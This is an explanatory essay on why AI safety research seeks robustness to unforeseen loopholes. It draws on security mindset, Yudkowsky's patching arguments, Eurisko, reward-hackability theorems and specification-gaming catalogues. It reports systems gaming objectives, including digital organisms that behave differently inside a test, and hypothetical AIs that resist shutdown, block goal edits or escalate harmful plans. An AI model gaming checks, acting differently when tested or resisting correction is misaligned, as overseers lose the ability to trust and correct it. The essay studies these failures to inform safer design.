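# Unknown unknowns and the case for making AI safe against every loophole

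## The argument that safety must cover failures nobody has imagined

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. As in any branch of engineering, much of the work starts with designers listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely each failure is, and guarding against the worst of them. The failures on this list are known risks, even when nobody can estimate their probability well. An unknown unknown is a way of failing that nobody has thought of. Because the list can't include these, some researchers in alignment, the part of the field concerned with giving AI systems the goals people intend, think it is the wrong place to start. They argue that a system more capable than its designers will find failures the designers missed, so the design has to be safe against every possible failure, foreseen or not.

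These researchers take much of their vocabulary from computer security. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Bruce Schneier described a car dealership whose service desk returned a customer's car when she gave her last name. The dealership meant to return cars to their owners, but its actual rule was to give a car to anyone who knew the owner's last name. That gap between the rule and its purpose is a loophole. An exploit is a particular action that uses the loophole, such as a thief overhearing a name and asking for the car.

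Under the worst-case standard, a safety proposal is acceptable only if no possible exploit defeats it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of this way of thinking, explained why that is so demanding in *AI safety mindset*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. A bridge builder has to find a design that stands up, while a security engineer has to find one that withstands every attack within an opponent's reach. A bridge also has to survive every load it meets, but those loads aren't chosen to exploit its weak points, as an opponent's attacks are. Even a long run of failed attacks is only evidence that the next one will fail too.

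### Accident and search

Yudkowsky illustrated that difference with numbers in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published in 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte of input per session. That is 8,000 bits, which gives 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10²³⁰⁰. A machine that fed the program a billion random inputs a second for the current age of the universe would get through roughly 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Its chance of hitting a bad one would be about 1 in 10²²⁷³, so in practice ordinary use will never reveal the fault.

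Someone who understands the program does not have to guess at random, and another of Yudkowsky's stories in the Arbital entry shows how much that can matter. A builder locks a password-checking program inside a fortress and proves mathematically that it answers only "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to everything else. The password has 20 characters, so if they are all lower-case letters, there are 26²⁰ candidates, about 2 × 10²⁸. But the program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker with a precise clock can find the letters one by one with at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the timing noise. The builder's proof was correct about which answers the program gives but did not cover how long the program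 takes to give them.

Cryptographers have known about timing attacks for decades, so this one was unknown only to the builder, who could have learned about it by asking a cryptographer. Asking an expert would not reveal a failure that no one has thought of, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish these two kinds of unknown.

In the MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky attributes the problem to optimization pressure, the strength with which a search selects for high scores and therefore for any loophole that produces them. An attacker's cleverness matters only if the program has bad inputs, and a strong enough search may find those inputs even when nobody is malicious.

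### The password file

The dialogue's main example is a computer that checks passwords. A designer who expects thieves will put the password file in a protected part of the disk, which shuts out every thief the designer imagined. But the design still depends on nobody reading the file, and the protective code may have a fault, or an intruder may reach the disk by a route that bypasses it. Encrypting the file only moves the problem to wherever the computer keeps the key. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, since an intruder who can read the disk directly can probably read them all. As long as the computer can reconstruct the password, somebody may trick it into doing so.

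The better solution, which has long been standard, is not to store passwords at all. When a user chooses a password, the computer runs it through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, and stores only the output. At login, it hashes what the user types and compares the two outputs. A thief who copies the file gets only these outputs, which the login screen will not accept as passwords. The designer no longer has to anticipate every way someone might read the file, including ways nobody has imagined, because the design no longer assumes that the file stays unread.

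Abram Demski argues in the wiki entry *Security Mindset* (2022) that a designer can go on finding and fixing flaws forever without arriving at a secure system. A secure system needs a positive argument that rests on as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, and ends with a meaningful guarantee.

The hash removes one assumption, but others remain. A user may choose "password" as a password, or an intruder may read the password from memory just after the user types it. Yudkowsky mentions both, and would still protect the file as a second line of defence. He also recommends writing down the remaining assumptions as bare facts: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as a random pick from about 10¹⁵ possibilities), and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. He breaks the second assumption down into one try per second on each of fewer than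 300,000 simultaneous connections, for less than a month. That allows at most about 780 billion tries, which keeps the chance of a correct guess below 1 in 1,000.

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may do, and a guarantee holds only against attacks the model covers. This one doesn't cover a thief who has copied the hashes and can test guesses on private hardware without the one-second wait. The limit of a trillion tries therefore depends, again, on the file staying unread.

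### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument about AI carries this reasoning over to systems that do their own searching. Its steps are scattered over a decade of writing, most of it Yudkowsky's, and in order they run:

1. Designers miss loopholes.
2. Capable systems search for whatever scores well, and so for loopholes.
3. Capability gains, meaning increases in what a system can understand or do, open loopholes that were not there before.
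4. Some failures leave nobody in a position to correct them.
5. Therefore only a design that is robust to any exploit is safe enough.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. *Security Mindset*, an essay that draws lessons for alignment, is by a security professional with more than twenty years' experience. The writer used to make developers imagine three ways to abuse every new feature, and still thinks it is probably impossible to list even every category of failure. Arbital gives an example from AI theory. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a general agent that maximizes a reward signal, and assumed that the agent's makers would control the signal. Nick Hay, Hutter's student, pointed out that AIXI would collect more reward by seizing the signal for itself. Hutter had missed a loophole, which fits the premise, but Hay found it on paper, without any harm done, in an agent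 that no real computer could run.

The second premise is more contentious. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, split it into two assumptions in a comment on the Arbital entry. He thought it "pretty defensible" to assume that a system built to maximize something might do so very well, but much more speculative to assume that training a system to do something impressive may yield a malicious superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with some other aim.

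Arbital's *Context disaster* states the third premise semi-formally. Let U be the quantity the AI maximizes and V what people actually value, with V = 0 for the outcome in which nobody runs the AI. Early on, the AI chooses from a narrow set of policies Π₁, and later from a wider set Π₂. The dangerous case is when the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U gives V > 0, but the policy in Π₂ with the highest expected U gives V < 0, even though U hasn't changed. For example, an AI that maximizes smiles and can do little besides its assigned tasks will produce smiles by doing those tasks well. With more options, it can produce more smiles by giving people heroin or making vast numbers of tiny smiling faces. Good behaviour in the first phase gives no statistical guarantee about the second, just as draws from one barrel give no guarantee about the contents of another.

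The fourth premise matters most to Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) he says that nearly all the lethality comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that could kill everyone if it went wrong. His *Irretrievability* (2026) adds cases from spaceflight. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so engineers could repair it from Earth. In November 1982 an update meant to fix a battery problem accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received anything again. Commenters on the essay mostly granted that there is a first critical try, but disputed how much people can learn from weaker systems beforehand. One observed that this is a question of quantity, which analogies with space probes cannot settle.

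Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them. They establish that it is not enough to list known risks and patch them, a patch being a fix that rules out one observed or foreseen kind of exploit. To get from there to robustness against any exploit takes a further premise, that nothing weaker would bring the risk down far enough. There are three obvious candidates for something weaker. A safety margin is strength or restraint beyond what the known risks require, as when an engineer builds a beam to hold several times its expected load. Redundancy means several safeguards, any one of which would be enough. Stress-testing means searching deliberately for failures, before or during use, and fixing what turns up. Whether these do the job depends on the case, and the four premises say nothing about it. (Whether any observation could count against the argument is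 a separate complaint, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, press against Yudkowsky.)

Yudkowsky does not ask for certainty. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful, useful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and in *Irretrievability* he denies ever having thought that mathematics could prove an AI safe. He uses the worst-case standard to choose among designs, without promising that any design will meet it.

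### A wall, or nothing that tries to get out

"Robust to any exploit" can mean two things. The first is a barrier that no exploit gets through, such as a sealed computer, a guarded off-switch, or a filter on everything the AI says. Yudkowsky thinks such a barrier is hopeless against a superintelligence. Schneier had distinguished cryptography that stops your kid sister from cryptography that stops major governments. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry adds a third grade, security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants, and calls it "unobtainable". Even people who had it would struggle to know that they did. A machine cut off from every network can still send radio signals through the pattern of its memory accesses. Its owners can put it in a metal cage, but there may be another channel they haven't thought of. Any AI that shows information to people also has a channel to those people,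 and nobody can guarantee that they are secure.

On the other reading, the designers build a system that never searches for exploits. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares barriers to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but the plan for operating the reactor should never involve a meltdown. Similarly, if an AI is looking for a way past its barriers, its design has already gone wrong, even if the AI doesn't find one.

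In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do harm, they should treat that as a bug today, however remote the scenario. He says NASA would not ignore code that blows up a rocket's engines when four planets line up just because no such alignment is due for a century. The test rules out some natural-looking designs. One has programmers watch an AI for sudden capability gains and press a pause button, which assumes they can always react in time. An AI that suspends itself after any unapproved gain does not depend on their speed. Likewise, the test favors a list of permitted actions over a list of forbidden ones, because only the first still holds when thousands of new actions become possible.

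As with the hash trick, the designer removes an assumption instead of guarding it. But the designer then needs to know what the system searches for, and that may be just as hard to find out. Nobody can make an AI omnipotent and watch what it does, so designers have to use their understanding of the design to predict whether it would pass the test. Wanted searches also tend to lead to unwanted ones. A capable enough system that looks for ways to fetch coffee will by default look for ways to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Arbital calls implementing the principle "a major open problem". *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes one current attempt, from the research organization LawZero. It proposes to build up a system's intelligence while limiting its goals and its means of acting on the world.

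Christiano's other objection in the Arbital comments was that work on exotic failures takes effort away from preventing mundane ones. Some proposals for controlling AI will fail for mundane reasons, for instance because they make a system a hundred times as expensive to run. A designer who assumes the worst therefore needs a reason to do so in the case at hand.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

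Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), lists several such reasons, having just caught himself running two of them together.

One reason to cover failures nobody has imagined is that something is optimizing against you. If ten smart people check a hostile AI's proposed actions, the AI will probably come up with something bad that they miss. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky's attitude is basically right here. It is no comfort that only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, and removing some but not all of the AI's routes past its training achieves very little. This reason depends on unknown unknowns, as the kilobyte calculation does.

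He had confused this with a second reason, which is that a search may be harmless in itself but run over a space that holds mostly bad things. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step during training, is not aimed at producing a dangerous model. If half the models it might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be 50 percent. The risk depends on how common dangerous models are, whereas the risk from a hostile search depends on whether any exploit exists at all. The designer still needs to estimate the share of dangerous models, though unknown unknowns may make that hard.

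Three more reasons have little to do with unimagined failures. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that survives this will also work in easier conditions, but the eavesdropper is a known risk. A researcher may also work on bad scenarios because effort counts for more there. If the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, a little progress raises it about 25 times as much when the chance of doom is 50 percent as when it is 1 percent or 99 percent. By the same reasoning, anyone who already puts doom above 50 percent should work on the hopeful scenarios. The third reason is what Shlegeris calls Murphyjitsu, stamping out many individually unlikely failures, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. He guesses that about a hundred failures are equally plausible. If each had an independent 1 percent chance, at least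 one would happen 63 percent of the time. That is a good reason to work through them, but they are known risks once somebody has written them down.

The last reason, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. Unknown unknowns contribute to this, since plans leave out things the planners never thought of. But the remedy for general optimism is a safety margin, which means marking down every estimate by some amount. Only the first reason shows that unimagined failures call for the worst-case standard, and it applies only where a search is actually working against the designer.

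## Patching an AI's goal one loophole at a time

The obvious alternative to the worst-case standard is to wait until a system does something wrong, or plans to, and then forbid it. Yudkowsky objects in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that forbidding one bad plan tends to lead the system to a very similar one.

His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. To make things easy for its programmers, he assumes that they can see the AI's plans before it carries them out and that it lets them edit its goal. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers give it more computing power, it understands the world better, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They add a penalty of 100 points for that. The AI gets a little smarter and plans to give them cocaine instead. They forbid every drug on the official schedule, and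 it looks into inventing a new one. They find a way to forbid the AI from forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it. They forbid machines, and it plans to pay people to do it. They forbid anyone to drug people against their will, wording the rule so that it doesn't shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals, and the AI plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. They forbid that too, and it goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage. Then it becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing its goal, and notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

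In round i, the AI maximizes a goal Uᵢ, and its best available option is Xᵢ, which people dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ meant to cover Xᵢ and everything like it. The AI then chooses something acceptable until it becomes more capable and gains new options. Its new optimum, Xᵢ₊₁, resembles Xᵢ but lies just outside what Pᵢ covers.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how patching works. As before, U is what the AI maximizes (here, happiness) and V is what people actually value. Each patch subtracts 100 points from U.

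| Capability stage | New option | U before patch | U after patch | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Odd jobs and jokes | 10 | no patch needed | 10 |
| 1 | Give people heroin | 60 | −40 | −50 |
| 2 | Give people cocaine | 58 | −42 | −50 |
| 3 | Pay others to drug people | 57 | −43 | −50 |
| 4 | Advertise heroin | 55 | −45 | −40 |
| 5 | Alter people's brains | 95 | too late to patch | −100 |

After each of the four patches, the best remaining option is odd jobs, at 10 points, and the AI seems fixed. But a new option needs only 11 points to displace odd jobs. A bigger penalty doesn't help, since a million-point penalty for heroin would still leave cocaine at 58.

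Yudkowsky thought of the heroin loophole himself, so it is not an unknown unknown. He claims that we can predict there will be another loophole without knowing what it will be.

### What the argument needs

Arbital lists three preconditions. One is that the AI must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that when one route is blocked, similar routes still lead there. Whether trained systems search in this way is disputed. Another is that the domain must be rich, with too many neighbouring options for anyone to be sure of having described them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a designer who wants a program never to play in the centre can check all nine squares and be certain that no other square is equivalent to the centre.

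Finally, the AI must lack an exact criterion for what people value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but the rules define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's idea of winning. Human values have no such definition. Even the single word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules that is very complicated to specify. "Make people happy, but not in a bad way" sounds simple because people already know what counts as bad. That instruction would be enough for an AI that also knew this, but an AI is unlikely to learn it from a handful of forbidden examples.

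In Arbital's *Patch resistance*, programmers write a shutdown function for an AI, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more by staying on. They penalize deletion, so it writes another function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalize running after a shutdown, so it builds a second system to carry on its work while it is off. Each patch fails because it blocks only one of the AI's many ways to keep its work going, not because human values are subtle.

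### A war game that changed its rules

The best-known real case that resembles this thought experiment comes from a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, so there were roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships. The game's designers had modelled it on a computer and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships, and most players built something similar.

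Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave the problem to Eurisko, a program that altered fleet designs, tested them against each other in simulated battles and turned the results into design rules. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that it fought about 10,000 battles. The program won the 1981 national tournament with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

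Lenat (1983), in *Nature of Heuristics III*, wrote that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" that the designers had not foreseen. Under the casualty rule, a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. It also exploited the rules with a tiny, unarmed ship that was too agile to hit. Repairs were allowed during battle, so a losing side could leave this ship in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and start again, as often as it liked. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

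The organizers then patched the game. In a draft of the changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) proposed to abolish repairs, give every attack some chance of hitting, and tighten a ban on robot pilots, which human players had been using to evade a limit on pilots. Someone who annotated the draft already worried that one new tactical rule would let players hide a huge warship between two small fighters. Housman had tried the proposals in consolation rounds and reported an "excellent reception".

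The ban on repairs took effect and made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. But Eurisko won again in 1982 with very fast ships that had no armour. The changes had opened more loopholes than they closed, according to Lenat's companion paper, *Nature of Heuristics II* (1983). For example, a damaged ship could now help its fleet by firing on itself and sinking, so that it no longer slowed the other ships down.

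That matches the pattern Yudkowsky describes fairly well, though only one round of patching was tested, and most of the account comes from Lenat. Eurisko also had help from Lenat, who went through its output every morning, threw out bad rules and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win. Eurisko's own goal was always to win, and it did. But it defeated the organizers' purpose, because they wanted a contest between plausible fleets and had no exact definition of "plausible" to put in the rules.

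The organizers never found a patch that worked. Lenat told Johnson that they asked him to stay away and said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

### What a patched reward can guarantee

Even without a run of failures, there is a mathematical reason to doubt that patches add up to a guarantee. It comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trying to collect reward. The designers usually can't write down the true reward, meaning what they really want, so they use a proxy. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

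J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never make the true score worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but a lower true score (1 versus 2), so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms gets a higher proxy score and a lower true score than another.

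That safety depends on the robot making a definite choice about each room. If it instead tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails, its expected score is ½ on both the proxy and the true measure. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true measure, so the coin toss ranks higher on the proxy even though it is the worse policy.

By the main theorem, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Each policy can therefore be plotted as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each nontrivial reward has a direction in which scores rise. Stochastic policies fill a solid region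 of this space. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small step within the region raises one and lowers the other, which makes the pair hackable. A patch may bring the proxy's direction closer to the true one, but the pair stays hackable until the two directions coincide.

It doesn't help to consider only policies with near-best proxy scores, or only nearly deterministic ones, because these sets also contain solid regions.

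When the set of policies is finite, there are gaps between the points that represent them, so one can tilt the direction of the reward slightly, until two policies tie, without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues used this to prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though their condition on the set was slightly too weak. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by requiring that the points not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the original result fails. If the true reward ranks A above B, a proxy can keep that order, reverse it or tie the two, and none of these gives a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and different from the true ranking. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that a good proxy exists, so designers who have patched their proxy ten times still have to find out whether theirs is good.

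This test is very strict. A proxy fails even if the reversal causes only a tiny loss, or if the proxy merely overlooks some good behaviour. A dishwashing robot's reward fails because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though the robot is very unlikely to do that. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less strict definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. Patching can prevent reward hacking in this sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a proxy repaired by its method does at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee is only as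 good as the reference policy, so the system can still fall well short of what people want.

### "New terms in the objective"

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) records a public argument among AI researchers in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at Facebook, defended patching. Stuart Russell had argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have some way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and thought objectives must be easy to update for that reason. He argued that societies have long corrected people and companies by passing laws, and that correcting machines should be easier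 because engineers can change their objectives directly.

He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved the opposite, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, since Facebook did change the objective, but only after the system had pursued the wrong one at that scale. The law is no clearer as a precedent. Arbital also cites it, as a case where people whose profitable scheme has just been outlawed often come up with another that is barely legal.

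Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, pointed out that badly written rules did only limited, local harm while the agents were weak humans. He said more powerful agents might find the gaps more easily and do more damage through them, leaving less time to react.

Ben Pace (2019), in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, made a similar objection in terms of security. It is often fine to fix an ordinary program only when some input makes it misbehave, but by the time anyone notices a hole in a government's computer system, an adversary may already be inside. Anyone who patches the hole and relaxes is assuming that nothing powerful is looking for the next one. Pace thought LeCun's main disagreement was a different one, that people can't usefully discuss the safety of human-level AI before they know how to build it.

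Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that there were more possibilities than Pace allowed. Shah suggested that people's abilities might grow along with their AI systems', or that each generation of AI might help align the next, so that no powerful adversary ever appears. The last possibility on Shah's list was "Maybe hacks are enough", which Shah didn't much like because it is unclear what counts as a hack. Shah hoped that AI systems would first fail in survivable ways, showing designers what they had overlooked. But that assumed gradual progress, and Shah would be much less optimistic if capabilities jumped.

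### A bad design, or a general problem

Replying to Yudkowsky under the Arbital article, Christiano agreed that an AI built to maximize something while avoiding a list of forbidden methods "looks totally doomed". He took this as a reason not to build one. He thought the heroin story refuted the approach of giving an AI an explicit goal, and he expected reasonable people to work on other approaches instead of repairing that one. Shah similarly thought that an AI with a simple explicit goal would break so many common-sense rules that it would be useless well before it reached human level.

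Yudkowsky wondered whether the real disagreement was about which systems would maximize something over a rich set of options. Christiano favoured approval-directed agents, which choose the actions their overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these would turn out to be maximizers too, once someone worked out the details.

Christiano is right that the story counts against maximizing a flawed measure and correcting it afterwards, not against alignment in general. But an overseer's approval is also a measure, and an action can win approval without deserving it. A new design avoids the problem only if it doesn't search hard for high scores on such a measure, or if the measure is right.

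### When the patches run out

In the invented table, patching is finished once no harmful option within the AI's reach scores above 10. If N harmful options within reach score above 10 and each patch removes at least one, patching takes at most N rounds. This works well when N is small and fixed, but it fails if capability gains keep adding options faster than people can forbid them. Designers can prevent that by restricting the AI to a list of approved actions, as Arbital recommends, or by limiting how hard it searches.

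They can also replace the patches with a better concept. *Patch resistance* gives an example from the history of AI, in which researchers tried to write logical rules for reasoning about burglar alarms. An alarm suggests a burglar, but an earthquake can also set it off, and an alarm during an earthquake probably doesn't mean a burglar. Every exception needed special treatment, and the exceptions multiplied. Causal models, which represent how likely each cause is to set off the alarm, handle all of them at once. Researchers didn't have to foresee every exception or apply a worst-case standard. But Yudkowsky thinks human values don't have a similarly compact description.

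The war game's organizers might have done better by stress-testing their rules. Ordinary players tested the new rules in the consolation rounds, but they weren't searching for loopholes nearly as hard as Eurisko. If the organizers had run a similar program on each draft, they could have found many of the loopholes before the tournament. A referee with the power to reject bizarre fleets would have added some redundancy. Neither measure would have required rules that no possible fleet could exploit.

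Their mistake also did them little harm, since all they lost was a tournament. The programmers in the heroin story are in trouble because the last loophole opens after they have lost the ability to edit the AI. Yudkowsky concedes that the ending might not be fatal if the AI reliably kept checking new plans with its users and letting them change its goal, but he would not want to depend on that.

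## Catalogues of specification gaming

Since 2018, researchers have gathered dozens of stories like Eurisko's into catalogues of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. Gaming a training reward is usually called reward hacking, though many researchers now use that term for any cheating on an automated check.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from digital evolution, a field in which a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes, scores the copies with a "fitness function", and breeds from the best. The organizers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 stories for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, with everyone behind a chosen submission becoming a co-author. Most of these stories had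 previously circulated only by word of mouth, because researchers usually fix the bug and move on when an experiment goes wrong in a funny way. Some of the 32 are about solutions that were better than anyone expected, or that resembled something in nature, rather than about loopholes.

The other main collection began as a blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), which merged several scattered lists into one public list. Krakovna included a case only if it was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. After the list attracted some attention, readers sent in more cases. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article, then brought the idea to a wider audience, comparing it to a student copying another student's homework. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, retells some of the early examples. In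 one, a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonuses and never finishes the race. In another, a simulated claw hovers in front of a ball so that a human judge thinks the claw has grabbed it.

### Three entries in detail

In one story from the 2018 collection, Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. They had a heavy head on top of a long pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

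Krcah could have anticipated this, because he was building on the work of Karl Sims, who had encountered the same problem in 1994. Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground and got tall, rigid ones that fell over, some turning somersaults to travel further. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began. A creature balanced on a pole would probably have toppled while settling, so the same fix might have worked for Krcah.

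Robert Feldt's 1997 case involved planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and software controls how hard the drums brake. Feldt wanted software that stopped the plane quickly with little stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions braked so hard that the number for the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

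Overflow is a familiar programming error, so a reviewer looking for it could well have found the loophole. Feldt could also have blocked this exploit without thinking of overflow, by adding an ordinary safety margin that capped the braking pressure at what a real cable can bear.

Of the three examples, Charles Ofria's would have been the hardest to foresee. He was studying how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster so that other effects wouldn't interfere with the experiment. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them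 and stop replicating until the test was over.

Ofria patched this by giving the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria finally tracked replication rates along each lineage and deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

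An experienced tester might have objected to the constant inputs. The second exploit is subtler because it works even when the test looks exactly like the real environment. Like the password hash, Ofria's last fix worked by removing an assumption, in this case that behaviour in a separate test predicts behaviour elsewhere. He found it by trial and error, which was feasible because the failures only wasted his time.

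### The missing denominator

In each of these entries, a designer missed a loophole. Catalogues don't measure how often this happens, because nobody submits the experiments that went well. Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended. They are comparing this with other surprises, so it doesn't show how often this happens across all experiments.

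The count could also be too low, since it leaves out exploits that nobody noticed and bugs that somebody quietly fixed. The choice of stories is also biased, because editors assembling a "greatest hits" collection will prefer a somersaulting pole to a dull accounting error, and a company has little reason to volunteer a failure that cost it money. The catalogues are therefore a poor guide to how much harm specification gaming does.

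A bigger catalogue has the same problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, sorted by a language model into overlapping categories. The model labels 217 of them, or 6.0 percent, as reward hacking. This figure is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many sessions gave no cause for complaint. The model rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79 percent of all the incidents and as severe in 121.

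It is also hard to judge from a catalogue what designers could have foreseen. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was after learning that it happened. An earlier record of the same trick, such as Sims's record of one that later appeared in Krcah's work, is better evidence that designers could have foreseen it than a reader's feeling that it was obvious.

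### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

In principle, a list of known failures can also provide an estimate of how much is missing from it. The Good–Turing rule, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, says that the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the share of cases so far whose kind has appeared only once. Suppose a catalogue has 60 cases of 13 kinds, distributed as in this invented example:

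| Times each kind has appeared | Number of kinds | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 13 | 1 | 13 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

Six of the 60 cases are the only ones of their kind, so the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is about 6/60, or 10 percent.

This works because six of the 60 cases are of kinds that don't appear among the other 59, so each of the six would have been new if it had arrived last. If pₖ is the chance that any given case is of kind k, the expected share of one-off cases among n is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. This is exactly the chance that a case arriving after n − 1 others is of a new kind.

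The rule estimates a probability, not the number of kinds still unseen. The statistician Anne Chao devised a rough lower bound for that number, which is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here it gives 6² / (2 × 3) = 6, so at least six kinds are probably still missing. If exactly six are missing, the 10 percent probability averages about 1.7 percent for each. Neither estimate measures how much harm an unseen kind would do.

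Both estimates assume that cases arrive independently and that the chance of each kind stays the same. A catalogue's editors break these assumptions if they leave out repeats. If they kept only one example of each kind in the table, they would have 13 entries, all one-offs, and the rule would put the chance of a new kind at 100 percent.

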